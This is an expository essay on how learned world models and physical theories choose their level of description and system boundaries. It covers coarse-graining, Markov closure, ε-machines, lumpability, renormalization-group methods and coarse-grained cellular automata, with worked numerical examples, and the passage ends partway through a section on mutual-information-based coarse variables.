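# How a Learned World Model Should Choose Its Grain and Its Boundaries

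## What the grain and the boundary of a model are

A world model is a representation, learned or built, that predicts how part of the world changes, often in response to actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding working models of the physical world in their minds and trying out actions there first. In AI, the phrase now covers systems as different as video generators and the learned simulators that robots use to plan. These systems all fit a simple description from *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works: a world model takes a current state and an action and predicts the next state.

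This leaves open what a state consists of. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, it may consist of pixels, objects, physical variables, or only the rewards and values that bear on a decision. Anyone who builds or trains a world model therefore sets its grain and its boundary, on purpose or by default. The grain is how fine the model's distinctions are, and the boundary is the line between the system it describes and that system's environment.

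No model can keep everything, so every model needs a choice of grain and boundary. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* includes omission in its definition of a world model, which compresses the world's changes of state under finite computing resources. *What Is a Macrostate?*, by Shalizi and Moore, illustrates how much must be omitted with the example of one cubic centimetre of argon. A full description of the gas takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, or some 80 exabytes. If the temperature, pressure and number of molecules are fixed, the only bulk quantity that can still fluctuate is the internal energy, which takes just 33.3 bits to specify.

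Better computers would not remove the problem, because the modeller is usually inside the world it models. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that is itself a finite piece of its environment's state. However large such an agent grows, the environment has more capacity. The big world hypothesis itself comes from Javed and Sutton and is a looser, empirical claim. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises it, in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment and has to act well with a limited understanding of it.

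### From molecules to one temperature

The finest classical description of the air in a heated room is its microstate, which lists the position and momentum of every molecule, six numbers for each. A coarser description divides the room into small boxes and records the density, temperature and velocity of the air in each. It still shows warm air rising from the radiator and cold air sliding down the window. An even coarser description is a single number, the average air temperature. Physics does not require a single level of description. Shalizi and Moore describe the same levels for fluids in general, from molecules through hydrodynamics to thermodynamics, and point out that physicists have well-tested theories at more than one of them.

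A macrostate is a class of microstates treated as the same. For example, swapping two identical molecules changes the microstate but not the temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) states that every microstate has exactly one macrostate. The classes therefore form a partition, meaning that they never overlap and together cover all the microstates. Coarse-graining is the many-to-one map from microstates to macrostates.

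Any measurement partitions the microstates by grouping those that give the same reading. A thermometer that rounds down to half degrees gives a finer partition than one that rounds down to whole degrees, because it only splits the cells of the coarser one. Often, though, neither of two partitions is finer. This is true of grouping the states of the room by temperature and by humidity, since states with the same temperature can differ in humidity and vice versa.

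Some groupings have a property that makes prediction much easier. A process is Markov if its present state carries everything its past says about its future:

P(next state | present state and whole past) = P(next state | present state)

Shalizi and Moore give the example of a particle moving at constant velocity. Someone who records only its position needs the last two positions to predict the next one, so the record is not Markov. If they record velocity as well, the record becomes Markov.

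Average air temperature has the same defect as position. Suppose the air in two rooms is at 20 degrees. The radiator in one has been on all day, while the other was freezing until half an hour ago and still has cold walls. The second room will lose heat faster, which past temperature readings indicate but the current reading doesn't. *Incomplete Air Mixing Reduces the Efficiency of Commercial Buildings* (Lin, de Chalendar and Mathieu, 2025) lists the parameters of a simple model of a university auditorium in Florida, with one temperature for the air and one for the walls. With those parameters, walls five degrees colder than the air draw about 3.8 kilowatts of heat from it, enough by itself to cool the air by 0.4 degrees an hour. A model that tracks only air temperature can be fixed by adding the wall temperature to its state.

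Although the microstate is Markov almost by definition, its coarse-grainings generally are not, as Shalizi and Moore note. Much of the difficulty of choosing a grain comes from this.

### Grain in space, in time and in causes

Spatial grain is the size of the region that one variable covers. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024), a field study of a detached house in Indiana, modelled the whole house as a single well-mixed zone of air and predicted its temperature well enough to control the air conditioner. In *Model Predictive Control of Heating Systems via Koopman-Operator Bilinearization*, Chanfreut, Shakhesi and colleagues (2026) simulated a five-storey building with a separate temperature for each of its 20 zones, since the zones need different amounts of heat.

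A model with one temperature per room can suit a thermostat in Indiana and still hide an effect that matters to a grid operator. Lin and colleagues studied buildings that serve the electricity grid as "virtual batteries" by raising and then lowering the power of their ventilation fans, or the reverse, within an hour. Simulations with perfectly mixed air had put the round-trip efficiency between 0.85 and 1.17, where a figure above one means that the building used less energy than it otherwise would have. Experiments on real buildings ranged from 0.39 to 2.46. When Lin and colleagues added one variable, the temperature of a pocket of cold air near the supply duct that has not yet mixed with the rest, the model's behaviour came closer to the experiments, at least qualitatively. They do not think that poor mixing explains the whole gap.

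Temporal grain is the length of one step. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) give the example of a person deciding where to have lunch, who thinks about the place and the route but not the muscle movements in each stride. A longer step can also destroy a variable's predictive value. Shalizi and Moore imagine a litre of gas whose pressure and energy someone records once a year. The molecules move so much between readings that one reading doesn't help predict the next.

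Causal grain concerns which interventions a model represents as distinct. In the building that Chanfreut and colleagues describe, one pump sends hot water to all the radiators. An engineer who wants another 200 watts in a cold office can open the valve on its radiator or raise the temperature of the water. If the model's only input is "watts into the office", it represents both actions in the same way. The finer model of Chanfreut and colleagues has separate variables for the valves and the water, so it can represent their different effects on the other zones. Opening one valve takes flow away from those zones, whereas hotter water warms them too.

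A model can be fine in one of these grains and coarse in another. A video generator, for example, may be fine in space and time, with a value for every pixel of every frame, but very coarse in causes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* warns about this case, because a plausible-looking video doesn't prove that the model captures what a robot's actions do.

### Where the model stops

A radiator's location inside a room does not settle whether a model should treat it as part of the room. Chanfreut and colleagues treat the heat from the radiators as something the controller adjusts. They treat the outdoor temperature, the sunshine and the occupants' body heat as known signals from outside, even though the occupants are in the building.

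In the full equations, each wall has a temperature that rises and falls with the air on either side. Because walls change temperature much more slowly than air, Chanfreut and colleagues take the wall temperatures as given in advance when planning. This puts the walls outside the system. They still warm and cool the air in the equations, but the air no longer affects them within the planning period. Lin and colleagues instead kept the walls inside the system as a changing variable and treated the temperature of the incoming air as a constant. Both choices seem reasonable for what each group wanted to compute.

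When the model belongs to an agent, something that receives observations and selects actions, the boundary includes an interface. This is the set of actions and observations through which the agent and its environment affect each other. A thermostat has a very narrow one, with a single temperature coming in and a single command going out. In the notation of Chu and colleagues, the environment has a hidden state x, and at each step t

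- the next state follows the probabilities T(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ), where a is the action, and
- the observation o follows the probabilities O(oₜ | xₜ).

With a reward added, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for an agent that cannot observe the whole state. The interface limits how fine a grain can be useful, because the agent cannot learn from experience to distinguish two states that lead to the same observations whatever it does.

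The boundary can also depend on the temporal grain. Lewandowski and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell one step ahead therefore requires only the cell and those eight neighbours, while predicting it two steps ahead requires the cell and the 24 cells surrounding it.

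### Dependence and intervention

Several of the proposals for choosing a grain or a boundary rest on conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if learning Y changes nothing about the probabilities of X for someone who already knows Z:

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) × P(y | z)

Mutual information measures dependence in bits. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. The definition uses entropy, H[X] = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), which is the average number of bits needed to specify X, and in the form that Shalizi and Moore give it reads

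I[X; Y] = H[X] + H[Y] − H[X, Y]

Two coins can illustrate both ideas. Suppose coins from one bag land heads nine times in ten and coins from another land heads one time in ten. Someone picks a bag at random, takes two coins from it and tosses them. Before the bag is known, each coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The probability of two heads is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41. Two tails has the same probability, and the two mixed results have probability 0.09 each. The joint entropy is therefore 1.68 bits, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.68 = 0.32 bits, which is how much information seeing one coin gives about the other.

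Now suppose the person announces which bag it was. If it was the first, the probability of two heads is 0.81, or 0.9 × 0.9, and the probabilities of the other results are also products of the probabilities for each coin. The coins are independent given the bag, so their mutual information given the bag is zero. Under the Markov property, the past and future are independent given the present in the same way.

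Probabilities of this kind describe how variables are associated, but they do not determine what would happen if someone intervened. To represent interventions, researchers use a structural causal model, which Lange and Kording describe as a graph without loops whose nodes are variables and whose arrows are causal influences. Each variable has a rule that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it, usually with some noise. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. The usual notation is P(y | x) for the probability of y when someone observes x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets x.

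The two can point in opposite directions. A high reading on a thermostat is evidence that the room is warm. Put a warm hand over the sensor, however, and the thermostat shuts off the radiator, so the high reading makes the room colder. (To keep loops out of a feedback system like this, modellers give each variable a separate copy for each moment.)

### The size of the choice

Even a system with only four states allows 15 groupings: one keeps all four states apart, one merges them all, six merge a single pair, three make two pairs, and four merge three states and leave one out. *Bell number diagrams* (Dickau, 1996) draws all of them. *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences OEIS, gives 115,975 groupings for ten states and more than 51 trillion for twenty. These counts don't include the choices of step length and boundary.

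Physicists have long accepted that people partly choose these groupings. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) grants that different physicists may pick different macroscopic variables and scales, but argues that the resulting entropy is still an objective answer to a question of human interest. That seems right, but it leaves open which questions to ask, what should select among the groupings, and whether the things people care about are still variables in the selected model.

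Researchers disagree about how to choose a model's grain and boundary. Shalizi and Moore hold that a good level of description is one that predicts its own future. Some statistical physicists keep whatever still matters at long distances and later times. Some theorists of causation look for the level at which causes are strongest. Others require a coarse model to correctly predict the effects of interventions. Much work in reinforcement learning keeps only the distinctions that bear on the task's reward. Another view is that a good variable is one that other observers would find for themselves. Some researchers believe that boundaries exist in the world as Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that, once known, make the inside independent of the outside. Others believe that the modeller draws the boundaries, much as Chanfreut and colleagues did with the walls.

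Settling that dispute would not by itself show that the selected model represents what people value. For example, a model that keeps only a room's average temperature has no variable for the draught from the window, which may leave someone sitting in it cold even when the average is 21 degrees.

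## The view that a good level of description predicts its own future

The average air temperature of a room predicts its own future badly, because two rooms at 20 degrees can have walls at very different temperatures. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and colleagues have been developing since 1989, offers a general way to find what such a measurement leaves out. It takes a series of observations and constructs the smallest set of states that predicts the future of the series as well as its whole past does.

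### Histories with the same future

A history is everything that an observer has recorded up to some moment. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

For example, a pump might run in two-minute bursts. Whenever it is not in the middle of a burst, it starts one with probability one half and otherwise rests for a minute. A logger writes 1 for each minute of running and 0 for each minute of rest. Because one burst can immediately follow another, the 1s come in runs of even length, and theorists call this the Even Process. The next reading is 1 with probability one half after a 0 or an even number of consecutive 1s, and is certain to be 1 after an odd number. The log therefore has two causal states, "free" and "mid-burst".

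A model that keeps only the latest reading loses information here. After a 1, it gives a 75 per cent chance of another 1, although the true figure is always either 50 or 100 per cent. Looking back a fixed number of minutes doesn't fully solve the problem, because a run of 1s can be longer than the window.

Any forecasting method groups some histories together. If it merges an odd run with an even one, it must give both the same averaged forecast and loses some of the mutual information between past and future. If it separates two histories from the same causal state, it stores a distinction that changes no forecast. Grouping histories by causal state avoids both problems, so it is the coarsest grouping that loses no predictive information. As Shalizi and Moore explain, every other grouping that keeps all of it is a finer version of the causal states, apart from histories of probability zero.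 The causal states also form a Markov process, even when the observations don't.

The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states. The pump is free two thirds of the time and mid-burst one third of the time, so its statistical complexity is

−⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓ ≈ 0.92 bits

No grouping with lower entropy than the causal states predicts the log equally well. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form a model called an ε-machine.

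### Are macrostates objective?

Shalizi and Moore apply this to an old dispute in statistical mechanics over whether macrostates and their entropy belong to the physical system or to the person observing it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that entropy measures an observer's lack of knowledge about the molecules. Shalizi and Moore object that this view has the absurd implication that an ice cube melts when somebody becomes ignorant enough about it. A follower of Jaynes could reply that ignorance affects only the forecast of melting, not the melting itself. But a purely objective view also has a problem, because it should single out one level of description, and thermodynamics and hydrodynamics both work.

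On this view, the choice of variables depends on both the observer and the dynamics. The observer chooses what to measure, which partitions the microstates. If the resulting variables don't predict their own future, the observer corrects them using causal states built from the history of measurements. Sometimes no correction is needed, as with the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium. A ferromagnet needs an extra variable because its response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, but its current magnetisation can stand in for that history. With a nematic liquid crystal, an observer may record too much. Its rod-shaped molecules are the same when flipped end to end, so an observer who records their direction as an arrow can treat opposite arrows as one value and predict just as well.

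Shalizi and Moore argue that a given set of initial observables has a unique coarsest refinement whose dynamics are Markov. The observer is free to choose the observables, but the macrostates that follow from them are objective. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026), what a model must predict changes with the context, and different sequences of contexts can require different partitions of the same microstates.

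Shalizi and Moore compare levels by their predictive efficiency, the share of the information in a state that helps predict the future. For the cubic centimetre of argon, with readings a millisecond apart, 28.9 of the 33.3 bits in the internal energy help predict the future, an efficiency of 0.87. The microstate has an efficiency of about 0.5 over a nanosecond and almost zero over a millisecond. They say that a coarse level emerges from a finer one when it has a higher predictive efficiency. But they have no explanation for why temperature is a good variable in almost every system while others, such as the direction of a liquid crystal's molecules, are useful in only a few.

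### When a grouping stays Markov

A modeller who already has a Markov model of the microstates can test a grouping without collecting histories. A grouping is strongly lumpable if all the states in any given group have the same total probability of moving into each group. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out a theorem of Kemeny and Snell that the grouped process is Markov, whatever the initial probabilities of the microstates, if and only if the grouping is strongly lumpable.

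Suppose a boiler can be idle, on standby or firing, and a light on its panel is on only when it is firing. The light merges "idle" and "standby" into "off". Two boilers differ only in what they do from standby:

| Current state | Next: idle | Next: standby | Next: firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (both boilers) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standby, boiler 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Standby, boiler 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
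| Firing (both boilers) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For a three-state chain with two states merged, as Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show in *Software in the natural world*, the test comes down to one equation. Here it is

P(firing | idle) = P(firing | standby)

Boiler 1 passes, because both probabilities are 0.2. Anyone watching the light can forget everything except whether it is on.

Boiler 2 fails because the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. When its light goes out, the boiler must be on standby, so the chance that the light comes back on at the next step is 0.50. If the light stays off for one more step, the boiler may have gone idle, and the chance drops to 0.44, then to 0.39 after another step with the light off. The forecast is different for each number of steps the light has been off, so the light has infinitely many causal states even though the boiler has only three states. Leaving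 out detail can therefore make the best predictor larger. Rosas and colleagues give a similar three-state example.

### Three kinds of closure

A macroscopic variable can be Markov without capturing everything relevant to its future. Rosas and colleagues adapt an example with four equally likely states, two in group A and two in group B. In each group, one state always leads to A and the other to B, with both states of the destination group equally likely. Someone who records only the groups sees what looks like a series of fair coin tosses. That record is Markov, so Shalizi and Moore's procedure would give the observer no reason to refine it. Yet knowing the current state would let the observer predict the next group with certainty, a gain of one bit of information per step.

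To detect such a gap, Rosas and colleagues compare two predictors of the same macroscopic variable. One is its ε-machine, built from the variable's own history. The other, which they call a υ-machine, is built from the microscopic history and groups microscopic pasts that give the same probabilities for the macroscopic future. They then define three kinds of closure:

- A variable is informationally closed if the microscopic past carries no more information about the variable's future than the variable's own past does, so that I[macro past; macro future] = I[micro past; macro future].
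- It is causally closed if the states of its ε-machine and its υ-machine correspond one to one. Every microscopic distinction that affects its future is then available in its own history.
- It is computationally closed if its causal states are groups of the microscopic process's causal states. A modeller can then obtain the macroscopic machine by simplifying the microscopic one.

They liken closed levels to software. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the result depends on a and b, not on what individual electrons are doing.

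The light on boiler 1 meets all three definitions, but the light on boiler 2 meets none, because its υ-machine has three states and its ε-machine has infinitely many.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, even though informational closure only compares two amounts of information and causal closure requires the machines to match state by state. The proof relies on the υ-machine being the coarsest grouping of microscopic histories that predicts the variable as well as possible. If the ε-machine predicts equally well, it must be at least as fine as the υ-machine. But the ε-machine is the coarsest optimal predictor built from the variable's own history, so it cannot be any finer, and their states match.

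For a spatial coarse-graining, where the macroscopic value depends only on the current microstate, informational closure also implies computational closure. If two microscopic histories give the same probabilities for the whole microscopic future, they also give the same probabilities for the macroscopic future, so the states of the υ-machine are always groups of microscopic causal states. The same is true of the ε-machine under causal closure. Computational closure does not imply informational closure, however. In the four-state example, the coin-toss record has a single causal state, which is trivially a group of microscopic causal states, but the record is not informationally closed.

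The restriction to spatial coarse-grainings matters. Suppose the microscopic process is a series of fair coin tosses and the macroscopic variable records the last two. The variable is informationally closed because its own past contains every toss. It has two causal states because the latest toss will be the first half of its next value. But the tosses themselves have only one causal state, since no toss helps to predict the next, so the variable's two states cannot be formed by grouping the causal states of the tosses.

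Closure connects to lumpability through the causal states, which form a Markov process even if the microscopic process isn't one. Under mild conditions on the causal-state process, an informationally closed spatial coarse-graining makes it strongly lumpable, and any strongly lumpable grouping of causal states is informationally closed. Computational closure is more fragile because it corresponds to weak lumpability, which only requires the grouped process to be Markov for at least one starting distribution. For example, if the four-state process starts in a known state, the next group is certain and the coin-toss description is wrong.

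A system can have many closed levels, so closure narrows the choice of grain but does not settle it. Rosas and colleagues show that these levels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two levels have a unique finest level coarser than both and a unique coarsest level finer than both. The lattice runs from the full microstate to a single group containing every state. In one of their examples, a walker moves at random around a network of tightly linked communities. The walker's exact position, its community and the size of its community are all closed levels, each coarser than the one before.

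### Molecules and memories

The Ehrenfest model, which Rosas and colleagues analyse, describes a gas in two connected chambers. At each step it selects one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules, the microstate has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while the number of molecules in the left chamber has 41. If the left chamber holds 30 molecules, the probability that this count falls at the next step is 0.75q, whichever 30 they are. The count is strongly lumpable and closed in all three senses. A simulation of how the gas spreads can therefore track the count alone without losing accuracy.

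Another case is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Its neurons take the values +1 and −1, and the connections between them store patterns that the network tends to settle into. For each stored pattern p, the macroscopic description records how closely the current activity x matches it:

Z = (1/n) Σ pᵢ xᵢ

A perfect match gives 1 and an exact opposite gives −1. Every neuron's input depends only on these matches, so they determine the probabilities of the next state. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the matches are informationally and computationally closed. The memory the network retrieves depends on the matches, not on which neurons produce them.

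Both results depend on symmetry, according to *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025). Swapping two molecules in the Ehrenfest model leaves the probabilities of corresponding moves unchanged. If a set of swaps or other relabellings preserves a Markov process's transition probabilities, grouping the microstates that they turn into one another produces an informationally closed level. Using fewer of the symmetries gives a finer closed level, so one system can have a hierarchy of closed levels.

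Rosas tested this on Hopfield networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. One closed level recorded the match to each letter regardless of orientation, and others kept some of the information about rotation or reflection. These levels predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random coarse-grainings with the same number of values. This supports the theory, but random coarse-grainings are a weak baseline, and the experiment did not compare closure with other principled ways of choosing a grain.

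### Closed but uninformative

Some closed levels are useless. If part of a microstate is pure noise, a variable that records only that noise is informationally closed, because nothing in the past helps to predict it. Conserved quantities are also closed, because their present value already fixes their future and microscopic detail can't improve the prediction.

Rosas and colleagues reply that a modeller should consider more than closure. They also compare the ε-machines of closed levels and treat levels with equivalent machines as the same. A noise variable and a variable that never changes both have one-state machines, so both count as trivial. The comparison also prevents two exact copies of a process from counting as separate levels.

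The same comparison separates conserved quantities that store information from those that don't. In a cellular automaton, a row of cells with values 0 and 1 updates by a fixed rule. Under rule 150, each cell adds its own value to those of its two neighbours and becomes 1 if the sum is odd or 0 if it is even. Each cell is counted in three sums, so the parity of the row's total (whether it is odd or even) never changes. If all starting rows are equally likely, this parity stores one bit. Under rule 60, as the paper defines it, each cell is counted in two sums, so the total is always even after one step and its parity stores nothing.

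This test deals well with noise and constants, but it doesn't show that the remaining levels are useful. Under rule 150, the parity passes the test, yet a forecaster would learn nothing from it about how the cells change. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that lumpability and causal closure show only that a macroscopic level is consistent with the microscopic one. In the paper's example, a fully consistent level makes no causal contribution beyond the finer levels.

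Rosas and colleagues say that causal states support claims about interventions only if the system is fully observed or its conditional probabilities still hold when someone intervenes. Otherwise, despite their name, the states are just the best available predictors. For instance, a log of barometer readings may have a causal state in which a storm is likely, but pushing the needle down will not cause a storm.

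### Estimation and approximate closure

Rosas and colleagues say that estimating ε-machines is the main obstacle to applying their theory to real data from large systems. The number of possible histories doubles with each extra binary reading, so most long histories appear rarely or never. *Topological phase transition in chaotic optomechanical systems* (2026) limits history length to log_k N, where k is the number of symbols and N is the number of data points. A million readings from the pump would allow histories of at most 19 minutes. *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (2025) chooses the length using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters.

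Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, gives an upper bound on the block length needed to identify a machine in which some finite run of readings reveals the current state. The pump is such a machine, because a 0 always means that it is free. For the pump, the exact probabilities of all blocks of six readings are enough to distinguish its machine from any other whose states are at least as easy to reveal and to tell apart. For one family of binary processes with a memory of m readings, the bound is 2m + 2, compared with 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 from the standard formula. With m = 10, that is 22 readings instead of 2,047. But there are still about four million different blocks of 22 binary readings, and the result assumes that their probabilities are known exactly.

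Some processes have no finite set of causal states to estimate. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) reports that processes generated by hidden Markov models, in which an unseen Markov process produces the observations, generally have uncountably many causal states. Their statistical complexity is then infinite, so it cannot distinguish them. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021) instead compares such processes by how fast their complexity diverges.

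In practice, a nearly closed level may be good enough. The light on boiler 2 fails the exact test, but knowing the boiler's full state improves a forecast based on the light's current reading by only about 0.026 bits per step. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) allows closure to be strict or approximate. *Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (2026) likewise examines how many state variables a model needs to reproduce chosen observables to a given accuracy.

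When exact closure isn't possible, the modeller has to decide how to measure the error. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) selects the macroscopic rates that minimise the squared mismatch with the microscopic ones. For boiler 2, this rule would set the chance of moving from "off" to "firing" at 0.35, the plain average of 0.2 for idle and 0.5 for standby. The long-run frequency is 0.44, because the boiler is on standby four times as often as it is idle. A modeller interested in typical behaviour would want the long-run figure.

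A small error at each step can also grow. *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (2025) measures how far the approximate model puts probability from where it belongs. This error can become very large over time, depending on whether the chain brings different starting distributions together or drives them apart. *Non-equilibrium functional inequalities for finite Markov chains* (2026) gives a way to judge the groups. Its error estimates are smaller when the system mixes quickly within each group, which makes sense because the lost detail then has little time to affect where the system goes next.

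Machine learning can automate part of the refinement that Shalizi and Moore describe. *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (2025) starts with the macroscopic variables that a researcher cares about and trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, to find the additional variables needed to predict them. One test case is the magnetisation of a collection of spins, tiny magnets that point up or down. The current magnetisation is enough to predict its future in the Curie–Weiss model, where every spin interacts equally with every other, but in the Ising model that the paper studies, the network has to find further variables.

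## The view from statistical physics: keep what matters far away and later

A system can have many closed levels, and some of them predict nothing that anyone wants to know. Statistical physicists also ask whether a variable still has effects far away and much later. Their main tool is the renormalization group, a procedure that removes a little fine detail from a model, works out how the remaining parts interact, and repeats. In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed a version that groups neighbouring atoms into blocks. Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a method of calculation and won the 1982 Nobel Prize in physics for it.

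### Removing every second spin

The simplest case is the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of spins that each take the value +1 or −1 and interact only with their two neighbours. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁), where K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. Neighbouring spins are independent when K = 0 and usually have the same value when the chain is cold, because K is then large.

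MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a set of lecture notes, coarse-grains this chain exactly. The first step is to sum over both values of every second spin. For a removed spin with neighbours s₁ and s₂, the sum is

exp(K(s₁ + s₂)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₂))

This equals 2 cosh 2K if the two neighbours agree and 2 if they differ, so the remaining spins still favour agreement by a factor of cosh 2K. A direct interaction of strength K′ would favour agreement by a factor of exp(2K′). Setting the two factors equal gives K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K, which is the same as

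tanh K′ = tanh² K

The result is another Ising chain with half as many spins, so the step can be repeated. The square has a simple explanation. The correlation between neighbours is tanh K, correlations multiply along the chain, and neighbours in the new chain were two places apart in the old one. Starting from K = 1:

| Steps | Original distance between neighbours | K | Chance that neighbours agree |
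|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Any finite K shrinks towards zero in this way, so spins far enough apart are practically independent, however cold the chain is. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) uses the same recursion to show that the chain has no phase transition.

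### Relevant and irrelevant quantities

A fixed point is a model that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0 and another at infinite K (zero temperature). Near a fixed point, a quantity is relevant if it grows with each step, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays about the same.

The same quantity can be relevant near one fixed point and not near another. Suppose a weak magnetic field h favours spins that point up. The MIT notes show that near zero temperature h doubles at each step, because neighbouring spins are nearly always aligned and the field acts on them together. At K = 0 the spins are independent, so removing one does not change the field on the others, and h is marginal.

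Coarse-graining can also erase differences between systems. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring spins is 0.6 all along one chain, and alternates between 0.9 and 0.4 along another. After one step, which keeps every second spin, the correlation between neighbours is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the first chain and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in the second. Nobody who sees only the remaining spins could tell the two chains apart.

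Something similar explains why different materials can share large-scale laws. In two or more dimensions, the Ising model has a further fixed point at a finite temperature, the critical point, where the material is on the verge of becoming magnetic. Near it, the temperature and the field are relevant, while most details of the interactions are irrelevant and shrink away. The spins could also represent two kinds of molecule in a mixture, or the full and empty cells of a gas. Systems with the same dimension, symmetries and range of interaction therefore follow the same laws near their critical points, which physicists call universality. This gives a modeller a good reason to leave details out, because the calculation shows which ones make no difference to those laws.

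### Running and projecting cellular automata

The Ising calculation concerns probabilities in equilibrium and does not involve time. Israeli and Goldenfeld apply the idea to systems that change over time in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They study the 256 elementary cellular automata, the nearest-neighbour family that includes rules 60 and 150, with black cells for 1 and white cells for 0.

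A projection P replaces each block of N cells with one coarse cell. The coarse rule f_B is a correct description of the original rule f_A if, for every starting row a,

P(f_A^T(a)) = f_B(P(a))

where f_A^T means T steps of the original rule. Running the automaton and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and then running the coarse rule. This is a deterministic relative of lumpability, with the extra demand that the coarse rule be local too.

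In their construction T equals N, so the time step grows with the block. An influence travels at most one cell per step, so over N steps a block depends only on itself and the blocks on either side. The coarse rule can then use three cells, like the original. But a model with blocks of ten cells gives a forecast only every ten steps.

Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Suppose we group the cells into blocks of two and count a block as black only if both its cells are. A cell is black after two steps only if it and the two cells on each side of it were black. Both cells of a block are therefore black after two steps exactly when all six cells in that block and its two neighbours were black, so the coarse rule is also rule 128. The projection would fail if a block counted as black when either of its cells was, because three half-black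 blocks would then look the same as three fully black blocks, but two steps later the middle block would be white in the first case and black in the second.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They first checked every projection onto two colours for blocks of two, three and four cells. Blocks of two were enough for about a third of the rules. A second search allowed more colours and used larger blocks, up to 12 cells for some rules. They suspect that they failed on the other 16 rules, including rule 30, because of limited computing power.

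Some successful coarse-grainings give useful descriptions. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, where a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Counting the cars in each block of two gives a three-colour automaton whose colours represent empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Rule 146 looks random, but with blocks of three it reduces to the very simple rule 128, which describes the decay of large black regions. Changing the detail discarded in this reduction can alter the fine pattern without limit in space and time, but it never changes the coarse one.

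Some of the rules are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation, and undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every question about their long-run behaviour. Rule 110 is one of these, yet it has a predictable coarse version. The pattern white-black-white-black-white can occur only in the starting row, so a projection that marks this pattern black and every other block of five white produces an all-white row after one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this is trivial. A better example is Albert and Culik's 14-state universal automaton, whose rule table is partly blank. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with a rule that leaves the cell unchanged, and found a four-state coarse version that tracks three kinds of persistent structure and whose cells never change.

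Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out reliable forecasts of some coarse features. But the coarse version may succeed by ignoring whatever made the system complex. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld give an example where each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Dropping the letters leaves a predictable system, but it doesn't help predict the letters.

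Numerical experiments by Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, though they have no proof. Coarse versions are common because a rule for large blocks is far from random. All of its entries come from one small table. By comparison, only about one in 16 million random four-colour rules has a valid two-colour projection. Israeli and Goldenfeld also agree with Shalizi and Moore that the system determines which descriptions are valid and the observer chooses among them.

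### Information about the distant environment

A block of five cells has more than four billion two-colour projections, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as blocks grow. *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) proposes a way to choose one. It divides the system into a block V, a buffer around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. The best coarse variable H is the function of V, possibly with some randomness, that has the most mutual information with E. The buffer excludes short-range correlations.

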